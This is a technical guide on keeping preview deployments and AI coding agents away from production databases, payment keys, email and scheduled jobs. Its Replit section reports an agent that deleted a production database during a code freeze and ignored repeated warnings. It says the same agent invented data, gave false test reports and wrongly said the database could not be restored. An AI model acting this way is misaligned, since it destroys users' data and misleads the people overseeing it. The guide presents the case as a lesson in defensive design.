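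On Netlify, each preview has its own instance of a Blobs store opened with `getDeployStore`, but not of one opened with `getStore`. The instructions that Netlify publishes for coding agents, available as skills.sh's *Netlify Blobs* (2026), call the choice of store a "footgun" (an easy way to hurt yourself) and warn that preview code can read, overwrite and delete production data. Netlify's engineering post *How we built Netlify Database for AI-native development* lists Blobs among the parts of an application that each preview has its own instance of, and calls the database the missing piece, which could suggest that all Blobs stores are separate. The documentation and the agent instructions are more reliable here because they describe the individual functions.

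The shop can't simply use `getDeployStore` everywhere. Each new production deployment would start with an empty store, and customers who bought tickets last week wouldn't be able to download them. Netlify's instructions for agents also suggest a different store name for each context:

```js
const tickets = getStore(inProduction ? "tickets" : "tickets-preview");
```

Here, `inProduction` stands for a reliable check of where the code is running. All previews would share `tickets-preview`, and customers' files would stay in `tickets`. But an agent can change this line on its branch, and the owner can't block previews from accessing `tickets`. Each blob belongs to one site, so giving the agent a second Netlify site to work on is a stronger solution.

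Netlify lets server functions in a preview write to stores outside the current deployment, but it is stricter about build plugins, which are add-ons that run during a build. Plugins can read any of the site's stores but write only to those of the current deployment, so a failed build can't overwrite production files.

Vercel's closest equivalents are Blob, for files, and Edge Config, for small values such as switches that turn features on and off. An application normally reaches them through credentials in its settings, so the owner can check whether production and previews use the same credentials. A cache that the platform manages may not appear in the settings, in which case the owner has to check the platform's documentation to see whether environments share it.

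### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Replit hosts applications that people build by describing them to an agent. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that in July 2025 Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production. That month, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin was building an application on Replit. He had declared a freeze, during which the agent was not to change anything without his permission.

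On 18 July, Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the production database. SaaStr says the database contained 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. In Lemkin's screenshots, the agent reports that it ran `npm run db:push` after the database appeared to be empty. Judging by its name, this appears to be one of the push commands that Madden warns about. Tianzhou writes that the command deleted every table.

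Much of this account comes from the agent's own messages, including its explanation that it had "panicked". A model generates such an explanation afterwards, when asked, and it may not reflect what led to the command. The Stack also pointed out that Lemkin hadn't published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. The deletion itself is well established, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it on 20 July. He wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database", and that this was "Unacceptable and should never be possible."

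The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database. He tried anyway, and the restore worked, he reported in a post on 19 July. The post is quoted in *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), the AI Incident Database's copy of an article from The Register. Masad later said that the agent hadn't had access to the right internal documents, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

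The damage was limited. Heise reports that the data was real but the application was a demo, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. The Stack thought calling it "production" was an overstatement. A busy shop would have more to lose, even with a good backup. If the ticket shop's agent deleted the orders at noon and the owner restored the database to its state at 9:00, orders placed after 9:00 would still be missing.

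Two things went wrong at Replit: the agent ignored its instructions, and development work used the live database. Most of the attention went to the agent, which SaaStr says kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters. Tianzhou concludes that a rule in a prompt is "a request, not a lock". But an agent that followed instructions could have caused the same loss if Lemkin had approved a change to the database's structure after the freeze and the agent had used the same push command to make it. If development had used a separate database, the agent would have deleted test data instead.

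Separation would not have stopped the agent from changing code during the freeze, or prevented the other behaviour Lemkin complained about, such as invented data, false test reports and the wrong advice about restoring the database. It also wouldn't have protected the live data from an agent that had the production password, or from a harmful migration that someone approved for release.

Masad announced that Replit had started separating development and production databases automatically. He also promised staging environments, where users could test a release before publishing it, and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Fortune (2025) quotes Lemkin calling these "good, important steps on a journey".

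According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now change only the development database. It can still read production data through a copy that Replit keeps up to date. This is useful for finding the cause of a bug, but it counts as a leak in the sense used here. When the user publishes the application, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to production. Before doing so, it flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the application on a migrated copy of the production database, and waits for approval.

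Renaming a column can still lose data at this stage. If the developer has renamed `seat` to `seat_label`, Replit asks them to confirm the rename and drops the old column's data if they don't. Users can restore a production database to a point in the past 7 or 28 days, depending on their plan. But Replit's *Data recovery* warns that this doesn't restore the code, so a user who goes back to the old column must also republish the old code.

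Replit took much longer to separate the databases of older applications. In *Development Database?*, a thread on Replit's forum, a user was alarmed to find a database full of real users' data labelled "Development Database". Some applications shared the same database, because copying an application on Replit's older system also copied its `DATABASE_URL`. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's post.

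### One test database for all previews

The cheapest way to keep the ticket shop's previews out of the production database is to connect them all to one test database. The owner pays for one extra database and fills it once with invented customers. Test orders then no longer block real seats, and the faulty button deletes 40 invented reminders.

Some tools also work better with a shared database. Rocicorp says that previews can share a single staging database, and that Zero doesn't yet work well with a separate database for each preview. Each database typically needs its own copy of Zero's server program, so a team that gave each preview its own database would have to run a copy for every open pull request.

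However, previews can now break one another. When the build of `seat-map` renames the column at 10:02, the live shop keeps working, but the preview of `reminder-days` can no longer save orders. An agent working on `reminder-days` may assume that its own change caused the error and start rewriting correct code. If it changes the column's name back in the database, it breaks the preview of `seat-map`.

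Ordinary test data causes conflicts too. If two agents both test buying seat F14, the second will find it taken. Reviewers may see a reminder disappear because somebody clicked the faulty button on another preview. Netlify's engineering post describes how teams sharing a staging environment had to hope that their changes wouldn't clash and that the environment still resembled production. Coding agents make clashes more likely because many can work at the same time.

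A shared test database therefore suits a small team that has a few open branches and rarely changes the database's structure. The team can reduce problems by using expand, migrate, contract for previews too, giving each agent its own test concert, and keeping a script that recreates the test data. Agents that change the structure at the same time need separate databases.

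## Does a separate database for each preview keep production data safe?

When every preview has its own database, a reviewer's test order can't take a real seat off sale, and two agents can rename columns without conflicting. Making a full copy for each pull request would be slow and expensive, so hosting and database companies offer database branches, which are writable copies that take up almost no space at first. A branch keeps the preview's changes out of the production database, but it often starts with real customers' records, which unreviewed code can then read.

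### How copy-on-write works

A database stores its rows in pages, which are fixed-size blocks (usually 8 kilobytes in PostgreSQL). With copy-on-write, a new branch consists only of pointers to the pages that production uses. The storage system copies a page when production or the branch changes it. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, explains the method with a four-page database. Suppose the ticket shop keeps customers on page 1, concerts on page 2, orders on page 3 and reminders on page 4.

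| Event | Pages that production uses | Pages that the branch uses |
|---|---|---|
| The platform creates a branch for the preview of `reminder-days` | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| A reviewer clicks the faulty button, which deletes all unsent reminders | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4b |
| A customer buys a ticket in the live shop | 1, 2, 3b, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4b |
| The team deletes the branch | 1, 2, 3b, 4 | None |

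When the button deletes the reminders, the storage system writes a new page, 4b, and points the branch to it. Production still points to page 4, so the live shop has all 40 reminders. When the customer buys a ticket, production gets a new page while the branch keeps the old list of orders on page 3, so the preview's data is out of date from then on. Deleting the branch removes page 4b, and page 3 can also be deleted once no other branch or backup needs it.

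Creating a branch takes about as long for a large database as for a small one, because the system doesn't copy any rows. In an AWS example, restoring a 2-terabyte database from a snapshot took an hour, while a copy-on-write clone was ready in about five minutes, most of it spent starting the new server.

Companies build this into different layers of the database. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) explains that Neon marks a position in the write-ahead log, the database's record of every change, and shares the pages that haven't changed since. Xata, another database company, copies disk blocks underneath an unmodified PostgreSQL.

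### The cost of 25 previews

Suppose the production database takes up 100 GB and a team has 25 previews, each of which changes 1% of its data:

```text
25 full copies:             100 GB + 25 × 100 GB = 2,600 GB
25 copy-on-write branches:  100 GB + 25 × 1 GB   =   125 GB
```

The second line assumes that the changed rows are next to each other. If a page holds 80 rows and the changes fall at random, the chance that a page has no changed row is 0.99^80, or about 45%. A system that copies whole pages must then copy the other 55%:

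```text
25 branches, scattered changes:  100 GB + 25 × 55 GB = 1,475 GB
```

A reviewer's test orders therefore take up almost no space, but a migration that fills in a new column for every order can take up as much as a full copy of that table. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neon required 43 times more storage under workloads with many changes to the tables' structure. The live shop also adds to the total, because when production changes a page that a branch still uses, the system has to keep the old version.

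Neon charges for the data changed in a branch, up to the branch's full data size. According to Neon's *What Postgres platforms support isolated databases per feature branch?*, its Launch plan includes ten branches, and each additional one costs $1.50 a month. Production and 25 previews would need 16 additional branches, which would cost $24 a month. Computing time is billed separately. Neon's *What are the best ways to give preview deployments on Vercel* estimates about $0.21 for a small preview database that is active for eight hours.

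One branch per pull request is a light load. An agent might need several branches in one run, such as one before adding a column and another before filling it, so that it can undo the second step without undoing the first. Agents that search many alternatives need hundreds or thousands. When Ang and colleagues ran a search of 1,000 steps, Neon completed only 3% of the steps because it limits how many branches can be active at once.

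### What the new database contains

Netlify Database, a PostgreSQL service built into Netlify, creates a branch for every Deploy Preview and every agent run. The branch contains a copy of the production data from when Netlify first created the preview. According to Netlify, only production deployments can access the main database. Netlify connects each preview to its branch automatically, so the owner doesn't have to enter a second address. If the faulty button deletes everything, the owner can reset the branch.

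A Neon database on Vercel also gives previews real data, but the team has to turn on branching. Neon's *Connecting with the Vercel-Managed Integration* covers databases that a team pays for through Vercel. When the owner connects one to the ticket shop, the form already has Production and Preview selected as the environments that receive the database's address. Unless the owner also selects the option to create a branch for each preview, previews use the same database as production and can delete real orders.

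With the option on, Vercel notifies Neon of each new preview through a webhook, an HTTP request that one service sends to another when an event occurs. Neon creates a branch such as `preview/reminder-days` and gives the deployment the branch's address. Later pushes to the same Git branch reuse the database branch, so if the faulty button deletes the reminders on Monday, they will still be missing from Tuesday's preview. An agent may then look for the cause in code it has already fixed.

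AWS took the opposite approach in the version of Amplify, its web application hosting service, that it introduced on 30 November 2026. According to GeekRadar's *The new AWS Amplify gives every preview a database* (2026), each Git branch gets a PostgreSQL database with the application's tables but no rows, and an empty list of user accounts. A team can load sample data with a command-line tool, but Amplify does not copy records from production.

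Other companies offer branches with or without production data. Neon has schema-only branches, which contain the tables without their rows. InsForge, which hosts databases and server code, lets a team choose between a full and a schema-only branch each time. According to Neon, Supabase branches created from GitHub pull requests start with sample data from a file, while those created in the dashboard can include production data.

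Two days after the Amplify release, AWS announced branching for Aurora PostgreSQL, its version of PostgreSQL. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* describes isolated versions of a production database for agents, with sensitive data masked. AWS has so far released the feature only as a trial version. HeadTopics' *AWS, 리인벤트 2026에서 오로라 PostgreSQL 신기능 공개*, a summary of a Korean news report, describes the process that branching is meant to replace, in which developers had to wait for a database administrator's permission and someone then had to copy the data and remove the sensitive parts.

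### Faults that depend on real data

Suppose the agent on `seat-map` wants to stop the shop from selling the same seat twice, and adds this migration:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders
ADD CONSTRAINT one_order_per_seat UNIQUE (concert_id, seat);
```

The migration succeeds on an empty database. It also succeeds on the sample data, because every invented customer has a different seat. But for concerts without seats, the live shop saves the word `STANDING` in the `seat` column, and one concert has 300 such orders, so the migration fails in production. A full copy of the production database would have revealed this during review.

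Real data can also show how long a change will take. GeekRadar points out that a successful test on two rows is weak evidence about a change to a table of two million bookings. In *Full-stack preview environments with DBLab 4.0*, Tsechoev argues for production-size copies because small test databases miss slow queries and unusual cases. Neon's *Create one branch per preview and per test run* also favors real data over invented examples. Tsechoev and Neon both sell database branches, but the standing-tickets example supports their case for real data.

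A full copy of the database leaves the live shop's data intact, but it makes 2,000 customers' names, email addresses and orders available to code that nobody has reviewed. If the agent adds a page that lists all customers to help it find a bug, and leaves it in, the page displays real people's details, whereas on an empty database it would be harmless. The agent may also query the database directly, and the rows it gets back become part of its prompt, which usually goes to the company that runs the AI model.

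A full copy of a database can also include login accounts. Neon's optional login service stores user accounts in the same database as the application's data, so a branch copies both. If an agent tests the "Delete my account" button on a preview, it deletes only the copy of the account. But the preview also holds account details that the test may not need.

### Masked and invented data

Masking replaces sensitive values while leaving the rest of a row alone. A team can run a script like this on a copy before any preview uses it:

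```sql
UPDATE customers
SET name  = 'Customer ' || id,
    email = 'customer' || id || '@example.com';
```

The 300 standing tickets are still there, so the faulty migration still fails. But the preview no longer reveals faults that depend on the masked values, such as a page that breaks when a customer's name contains an apostrophe. The script can also leave people identifiable. Someone who knows where a friend sat at two concerts may be able to find the friend's other orders, and a column for comments may contain phone numbers that the script misses.

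Masking one copy and creating all the preview branches from it is better than masking each branch separately, which would rewrite the customer table every time and might not finish before the preview's build starts. Neon's integration makes this possible because previews always copy the project's default branch, while production can use a different one. The team can make the masked copy the default branch, but has to refresh it from time to time.

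Dynamic masking instead changes what a query returns and leaves the stored values unchanged, according to AWS's *Amazon Aurora now supports PostgreSQL 17.6* (2025). AWS's *Amazon Aurora PostgreSQL introduces dynamic data masking* (2025) describes rules that depend on the database role, which is roughly the user name that a program connects with. The data is therefore protected only if the preview connects with a restricted role. If someone enters the live shop's database password for previews, the previews' code may get the real names. MarketBeat also calls the masking in the new Aurora branches dynamic, so those branches may still contain the original values. AWS argues that an older method, masked views, is weaker because a skilled user can write complex queries that expose the data underneath.

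A team can avoid using real records by generating fake ones. An agent can write a script that creates 2,000 customers in a few minutes. The data includes only the unusual cases that the script's author knows about, but the team can add others, such as the standing tickets, after they cause problems.

| What the preview's database contains | Does the faulty migration fail during review? | What can the preview's code read? |
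|---|---|---|
| A full copy | Yes | All 2,000 customers' details |
| A copy with names and email addresses replaced | Yes | Real orders, which may identify some people |
| Real data behind dynamic masking | Yes | Whatever its database role allows |
| Invented data | Only if the data includes a standing concert | No real person's details |
| Empty tables | No | Nothing |

Invented data is the best choice for most previews, since testing something like a new reminders menu doesn't require real customer data. The team can test migrations separately. After a person has read the migration, an automated job runs it on a full copy of the production database, reports whether it worked and how long it took, and deletes the copy. The preview's other code never runs on that copy. The job can still reveal a little customer data, because PostgreSQL's error messages may include values from the rows that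 caused the failure.

### Data protection law

AWS advertises masking as a way to help companies comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), among other rules. The GDPR covers personal data wherever a company copies it, so the shop has the same duties for its previews as for its live site. It may use the data only for purposes compatible with its original purpose for collecting it. It must not use more data than it needs or keep it longer than necessary, and it must protect the copies appropriately. Copying every customer's email address to check the default value in a menu is therefore hard to justify, while copying orders without names to test the seat migration is much easier to defend.

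In October 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a test database kept by Digi, a Hungarian internet provider. Digi had copied customers' data into the database in 2018 after a server fault, and still had it about a year and a half later, when an ethical hacker gained access to it. The court held that using customer data to test and correct errors can be compatible with the purpose the data was collected for, but that a company may not keep the test database longer than this work requires.

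Masked data usually remains personal data under the GDPR if someone could use other information to link it back to a person. The GDPR does not cover truly anonymous data or data about invented customers.

Copy-on-write also complicates deletion requests. If customer 1873 asks the shop to delete her data and the owner deletes her row in production, the system keeps the old page for every branch that still uses it. Her name and email address remain in those previews until someone deletes them there too.

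### When a preview uses the main database anyway

With a database rented through Vercel, the branch's address overrides the general Preview value for one deployment. If the deployment doesn't receive the branch's address, it uses the general value, which may be the main database's address. In an undated forum post, *Vercel Neon integration, preview deployments*, a user reports that previews kept using the main branch's settings even though automatic branching was turned on. The post doesn't identify a cause.

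Such reports can be mistaken. In another thread, *Vercel Integration Preview Deployment not using Neon Branches in environment variables*, sunny-green made the same complaint after checking Vercel's dashboard, but the previews were using their own branches. The dashboard doesn't show the branches' addresses because Neon supplies them only at deployment.

But sunny-green had found that `vercel env pull`, which copies settings to a developer's machine, returned the main database's address even when asked for one preview branch's settings. Someone explained in the thread that Neon doesn't save the branch addresses in Vercel's settings, and Neon's current documentation confirms this. An agent that pulls the preview's settings and then tests on a local development server can therefore change the main database, even though the hosted preview of the same code is safe.

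Users describe similar problems with other tools. Duquando, in *Vercel integration and Supabase branching*, reports that Supabase created a branch for each pull request but the preview on Vercel used production's settings. After Duquando turned off an option that copies settings to previews, the previews had no Supabase settings at all. Tee (2026), in *v0 chat uses production environment variables and fails to create NeonDB branch*, reports that a new chat in v0, Vercel's AI coding tool, got its own Git branch but no database branch, and ran with production's settings. Tee's application runs migrations whenever it starts, so just starting the agent's copy could have changed the live tables. These individual accounts don't show how common the fault is.

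Neon's other arrangement with Vercel, for teams that pay Neon directly, should make this failure less likely. By default, Neon saves permanent database settings only for Production and Development, and supplies the database address separately for each preview deployment. If that address doesn't arrive, the preview should have no database address unless someone has entered one by hand.

### Branches that outlive the pull request

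Amplify keeps a preview's database after somebody merges or closes the pull request. GeekRadar reports that the preview's server goes to sleep when nobody uses it, but the stored data remains and counts towards the bill.

Neon's *Managing Vercel preview branch cleanup* describes a longer delay in deleting databases rented through Vercel. Neon deletes a database branch when Vercel deletes the last deployment for its Git branch. Vercel keeps previews for 180 days after creation by default, so a preview created just before the pull request closes leaves a database behind for about six months. If the ticket shop's agents open ten pull requests a week and nobody cleans up, roughly 260 copies of the customer table will accumulate.

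Some branches can last even longer. Vercel exempts a number of recent deployments, typically ten, from automatic deletion, so a project with little activity may keep its old databases indefinitely. According to *Deployment retention policies now preserve active branch deployments* (2026), Vercel also no longer deletes the latest preview of a branch with an "open or unmerged" pull request. This keeps a preview available during a slow review, but it also keeps the database of a pull request that an agent opened and everyone forgot. If "unmerged" includes pull requests that were closed without merging, their databases are kept too.

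When a team pays Neon directly, Neon instead checks whether the Git branch still exists. It checks only when the team creates another preview, so it doesn't check idle projects. Renaming a branch can also cause Neon to delete the wrong branch.

Vercel recommends keeping previews for only 30 days. To remove the database branch sooner, a team can use Neon's GitHub Action (an automated task that runs on GitHub), which deletes the branch as soon as the pull request closes. Old preview addresses then stop working properly, which is usually what the team wants. A team that creates branches with its own scripts can give each one an expiry time of up to 30 days, but Neon's Vercel integration doesn't set one automatically. Neon introduced expiry times partly because people forget to delete branches and agents can create thousands of them.

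### Is there "no risk" from an agent?

Netlify says that because every agent run has its own database branch, there is "no risk of an agent corrupting production data or breaking the live site", and that it is safe to let agents "ship work end-to-end". In *Agentic Data Environments*, Ang and colleagues make a distinction that is useful for testing this claim, between state safety and data safety. Branching provides state safety, because an agent can experiment on a copy without damaging the original. It doesn't provide data safety, which concerns where information may go and what an agent may do with it.

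On state safety, Netlify is right about what a preview does through its own database connection. The faulty button deletes 40 copied reminders and the live shop keeps its own. But shipping work end-to-end includes publishing it, and Netlify then runs the agent's migrations on the production database automatically. Suppose the agent sees that its seat constraint fails on the branch, and solves the problem by removing the duplicates first:

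```sql
DELETE FROM orders a
USING orders b
WHERE a.concert_id = b.concert_id
  AND a.seat = b.seat
  AND a.id > b.id;
```

The migration now succeeds, and the preview works. After the merge, the migration deletes 299 of the 300 real standing tickets. The reviewer could have noticed the missing orders in the branch, but the branch doesn't protect production from a migration that the team approves or that an agent publishes without approval.

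Netlify also has a button called "Apply to production", which copies new and changed rows from a branch to the main database. This helps when an agent has imported a spreadsheet that the owner wants on the live site. But many tables number their rows automatically, and Netlify warns that the branch and production continue counting from the same number. Suppose the last order is number 900 when Netlify creates the branch. A reviewer's test order becomes number 901, and so does the next real order in the live shop. Netlify lists the test order as a change to order 901, and if the owner selects that change, the test order overwrites the customer's order.

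Someone with write access has to choose the rows and confirm, and the button never deletes rows from production. Netlify recommends long random identifiers for tables whose rows a team expects to copy this way, because two databases are extremely unlikely to generate the same one.

A branch also covers only the database. The preview may still share a file store with the live shop, and the copied list of 40 unsent reminders contains real email addresses, which the preview can send to if it has a working email key. Ang and colleagues call database branching "necessary but not sufficient" because agents also use files, caches and outside services.

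Netlify's claim doesn't mention data safety. If the agent's code sends the customer table to an outside statistics service, production remains exactly as it was, but 2,000 people's details have left the company. Ang and colleagues propose data flow control, a set of rules about which data may go where. A rule for the ticket shop might allow reports to contain total sales but never one customer's orders. Their system adds such rules to the database's own queries, and in tests on five database systems this caused almost no slowdown. Asking an AI model to check each query worked poorly: GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both older models, achieved an F1 score of only 0.4 on a simple rule. (This score combines missed violations and false alarms, and a perfect result is 1.)

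An agent can follow rules for single queries and still learn what one customer spent. It could request total sales for a concert, then the total without customer 1873, and subtract the second from the first. Preventing this requires tracking information across queries, files, prompts and outside services, which Ang and colleagues describe as a goal for further research. For now, the owner can protect customers from this kind of leak more reliably by leaving their records out of the preview's database.

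## How can a preview charge real cards or message real customers?

A database branch protects the ticket shop's records, but other companies charge the cards and deliver the emails. If a preview has the live payment key, perhaps because the owner entered one value for every environment, the payment company treats the preview's requests like any others from the shop.

The owner can reset a database branch to recover 40 deleted reminders, but reversing a charge requires a refund, which can take days to reach the customer. Payment companies such as Stripe also usually keep the fee for the original charge. At 2.9% plus 30 cents, a common rate in the US, ten refunded orders of $45 cost the shop about $16. The owner can't take back an email or text message, and can only send another one to apologize.

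Deleting the preview doesn't undo charges or messages, and it doesn't stop ones already scheduled. If a reviewer tests a membership with monthly payments, the payment company keeps charging the card after the preview is gone. If the code has asked the email company to send a message on Friday, the message goes out even if the team deletes the preview on Thursday. Deleting the preview's database also removes the test order, so when a customer complains about a charge, the shop's staff may find no order that explains it.

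### One test purchase

Suppose the preview of `seat-map` has its own copy of the production database, in which the last order is number 900, but still uses the live keys. A reviewer logs in as customer 1873, who once saved a card with the shop, chooses seat F14 and presses Buy. The server function saves order 901 in the copy and then makes three requests:

```js
await payments.charge({ customer: "cus_1873", cents: 4500, order: 901 });
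await email.send({ to: customer.email, template: "ticket", order: 901 });
await analytics.track("purchase", { dollars: 45 });
```

| Service | With live keys | With test keys |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The company charges customer 1873's card $45 | No money moves |
| Payment webhook | The live shop gets a message that someone has paid for order 901 | The message goes to the address for test events, if the team has registered one |
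| Email | Customer 1873 gets a ticket that doesn't exist in the live shop | The email company accepts the message but doesn't deliver it |
| Analytics | The sales report is $45 too high | The sale appears in a separate test report |

A preview can charge a real card without anyone typing in the card number. The copied customer table contains identifiers such as `cus_1873`, under which the payment company stores each customer's card. Anyone with the live key can use the identifier to charge that card. A masking script that replaces only names and email addresses leaves the identifier in place.

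The webhook can also change production data, even though the preview has its own database. The next real order in the live shop is also number 901. If the customer who placed it has reserved a seat but not yet paid, the live shop may mark the order as paid when it receives the webhook for the reviewer's purchase, and send the customer a free ticket.

A team may give previews a test payment key but forget about email. A purchase in the preview then charges no real card, but customer 1873 still gets an email with a ticket for a concert they never booked, and may suspect that someone has stolen their card. In *Scope environment variables*, Copes suggests asking, for each setting, what would happen if the wrong environment used it. He recommends giving previews a test database, a test payment key and an email service in sandbox (test) mode.

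The analytics error is the hardest to notice because nobody gets a bill or a message. An agent that tests the checkout ten times adds $450 of sales to the report, and the owner may conclude that the new seat plan is popular.

### How 40 reminders become 1,000 extra emails

A full copy of the production database includes the 40 unsent reminders, each for a different customer. The morning job works roughly like this:

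```js
for (const r of await db.unsentReminders()) {
  await email.send({ to: r.email, text: r.text });
  await db.markSent(r.id);
}
```

Suppose the shop has 25 previews, each with its own copy of the database and the live email key, and the job runs once in each of them. Every copy has its own list of unsent reminders, so marking one as sent in one copy has no effect on the other 24:

```text
25 previews × 40 reminders   = 1,000 extra emails
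1,000 emails ÷ 40 customers  = 25 extra emails each
```

Each customer also gets the correct reminder from the live shop, for a total of 26. The extra reminders may have the wrong wording or date, since each branch has its own version of the code. A thousand is the maximum, and the number could be lower because a copy made after the live job has run contains no unsent reminders from that morning.

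Separate databases make this problem worse. If all 25 previews used the production database, the first job to finish would mark the reminders as sent, and later jobs would have none left to send. Customers would get one email each, though possibly from unfinished code. Jobs that started at the same moment could still send duplicates. If all the previews shared one test database, they would send 40 extra emails. Resetting a preview's database can also cause the preview to send the same reminders again.

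The owner could make any of these changes:

| Single change | Extra emails if the job runs on its timetable | Extra emails if someone starts it by hand in every preview |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Turn off the timetable in previews | 0 | 1,000 |
| Mark all reminders as sent in each new copy | 0 | 0, until someone creates new reminders there |
| Replace the live email key in previews with a test key | 0 | 0 |

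Replacing the preview's key is the best choice because it also stops ticket confirmations, password resets and any other email the code sends. The owner must also replace the live key itself to cut off older previews, as with a database password.

Replacing customers' addresses with invented ones at `example.com` also protects customers, since nobody receives mail there. But with the live key, the email company would record 1,000 failed deliveries. Email companies may suspend accounts with many failures, which would stop the live shop from sending tickets.

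Code often avoids duplicates by checking whether it has already done something. Vercel's *Managing Cron Jobs* recommends this check because Vercel occasionally starts the same scheduled run twice. The check works within one database, but 25 copies of the database hold 25 separate records of what the code has sent. Some email companies let the code attach an identifier to each message, and they ignore a second message with the same identifier. That could stop duplicates from different previews if every branch still uses the same identifiers. A preview could still send the first copy, which might be faulty.

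### Do scheduled jobs run in previews?

On Vercel, a scheduled job (a cron job) is a server function with its own web address. Vercel's *Cron Jobs* explains that Vercel starts it by sending a request to the production deployment at the scheduled time. Previews don't get these requests, so the 25 previews wouldn't send anything in the morning.

But anyone who can open a preview can start a cron job by visiting its address, for example `/api/reminders`, and Vercel recommends this as the way to test jobs there. An agent asked to check the reminder feature will probably do the same. The job then uses whatever database and email key the preview has. Vercel lists updating Stripe subscription quantities as a common use for cron jobs, so one test request with a live key could change what customers pay each month.

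To prevent unauthorized requests, Vercel suggests a setting called `CRON_SECRET`, which it sends along with each scheduled request. The code rejects requests without the right value:

```js
const secret = process.env.CRON_SECRET;
if (!secret || request.headers.get("authorization") !== `Bearer ${secret}`) {
  return new Response("Unauthorized", { status: 401 });
}
```

If the owner sets `CRON_SECRET` only for production, this code rejects every request in a preview because `secret` is empty. Without the `!secret` check, the preview would accept any request that sent `Bearer undefined`.

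Vercel is replacing cron jobs with a feature called Schedules. Vercel says its command-line tool can manage schedules in production, in a custom environment, on a preview branch and during local development. This suggests that schedules can run outside production, so a team that switches should check whether its jobs start running in previews.

Netlify's rules are stricter. According to its *Scheduled Functions*, scheduled functions run on their timetable only in published deployments, and nobody can start them by visiting a URL. A person can still start one with the "Run now" button in Netlify's dashboard, which Netlify (2025) added partly for testing scheduled functions in Deploy Previews. If the preview has the live email key, pressing the button once sends up to 40 emails.

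Other services do run jobs in previews. Deno runs them for Git branches as well as for production. Trigger.dev, which runs background jobs for applications hosted elsewhere, uses a schedule in every environment, including previews, unless the developer lists the environments:

```js
cron: { pattern: "0 9 * * *", environments: ["PRODUCTION"] }
```

Nika, in *Cron jobs running from Preview Deployments*, describes what happened on Convex, the database and server-code host. A new job was supposed to post one message in Slack, a workplace chat service. Five messages arrived, four of them from previews with older versions of the code. Someone in the thread suggested a setting called `RUN_CRONS` that would exist only where jobs should run. Another person pointed out that Convex can give new previews a default value, but warned that all settings are text. The word `false` counts as true in a simple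 JavaScript check:

```js
if (process.env.RUN_CRONS) {           // "false" is text, so this is true
  await sendReminders();
}
if (process.env.RUN_CRONS === "on") {  // runs only if the value is "on"
  await sendReminders();
}
```

Some teams want to run cron jobs before release to find out whether two jobs interfere with each other. In *Workaround for CRON jobs on Preview*, andy-8337 planned to get around Vercel's restriction with a second project whose production cron jobs would call an address in the preview, but called the idea "incredibly hacky and not terribly secure". The workaround would also remove the protection that the restriction provides, so the preview would need test keys first.

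### Test messages that reached the public

Nika's extra messages went only to colleagues. In two better-known cases, test messages reached the public, but neither is known to have involved a coding agent or a preview deployment.

On 17 June 2021, the streaming service HBO Max sent an email with the subject "Integration Test Email #1" to some of the subscribers on its mailing list. Its only text said that the template was for integration tests, which check whether parts of a system work together. HBO Max apologized and blamed an intern. The company didn't explain how a test came to use real addresses, so it's unclear whether separate keys would have prevented the mistake.

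In February 2020, owners of Samsung phones in several countries got a push notification from the Find My Mobile app that contained only the number 1, shown twice. Samsung said it had sent the notification unintentionally during an internal test. Some owners worried that someone had broken into their phones, because the app is used to locate and lock lost devices.

Recipients could see that something was wrong with both messages, but a ticket shop's preview would send messages that look genuine. If the agent's unfinished code miscalculates the date, 40 people may arrive at the concert hall on the wrong evening.

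### Forms submitted in a Netlify preview

Netlify can collect what visitors enter in a form, such as the ticket shop's contact form, without server code. It can then notify the shop's staff by email or Slack, or send the submission to another program through a webhook. A team can turn on notifications for one form or for every form on the site.

A test submission from a preview probably triggers these notifications too. A reply in *Do Forms & Functions not show/work until site is "published"?*, a thread on Netlify's forum, says that forms from every branch appear in the same list, and a reply in *Form problems, form debugging, 404 when submitting* confirms this. Netlify's instructions for notifications don't mention an exception for previews. None of these sources directly describes a notification from a preview, so a team should submit one test form from a preview and see what arrives.

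The notification emails can go only to members of the Netlify team or, where Netlify offers this, to people who have confirmed that they want them, so they can't reach arbitrary customers. The likely harm is that staff waste time on an invented complaint. But Netlify also lets ChatGPT subscribe to form submissions and respond to them automatically, so a test complaint could trigger a response from another AI system.

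A form can contact customers if the team adds code to do so. In *Submission-created not triggered on form submit*, aidanm1999 describes a contact form that emails a thank-you to the person who filled it in and sends the details to the staff. The form worked on the team's staging site, a separate Netlify site for testing, but not on the live one. A reviewer who tests such a form with a real customer's address will send that customer an email.

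The forum reply recommends testing forms on a second Netlify site built from the same repository. The second site has its own list of forms, and the team can leave notifications off there. Someone has to copy the necessary settings to it, though, and copying all of them would also copy the live keys.

### Webhooks in both directions

A preview can cause trouble by asking a live service to send it events. Suppose the shop's code registers its own address with the payment company each time it starts, so that the owner doesn't have to do it by hand:

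```js
await payments.webhooks.create({ url: `${myAddress}/api/payment-events` });
```

With the live key, the preview registers its address alongside the live shop's, and the payment company sends every event to both. When a real customer buys a ticket, the live shop emails it, and the preview's code may email another. The preview also receives payment events for customers who aren't in its database. After the team deletes the preview, the payment company keeps sending events to an address that no longer works, until someone removes the registration or the company stops trying.

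Some services allow only one webhook address. On the messaging service Telegram, for example, registering a new address for a bot replaces the old one. If the ticket shop answers customers' questions through such a bot, starting a preview with the live bot's key diverts all their messages to the preview, and the live shop stops answering even though nobody has changed its code. A separate test bot prevents this. The team can also register live addresses by hand and, if the service offers them, give previews keys that can't create webhooks.

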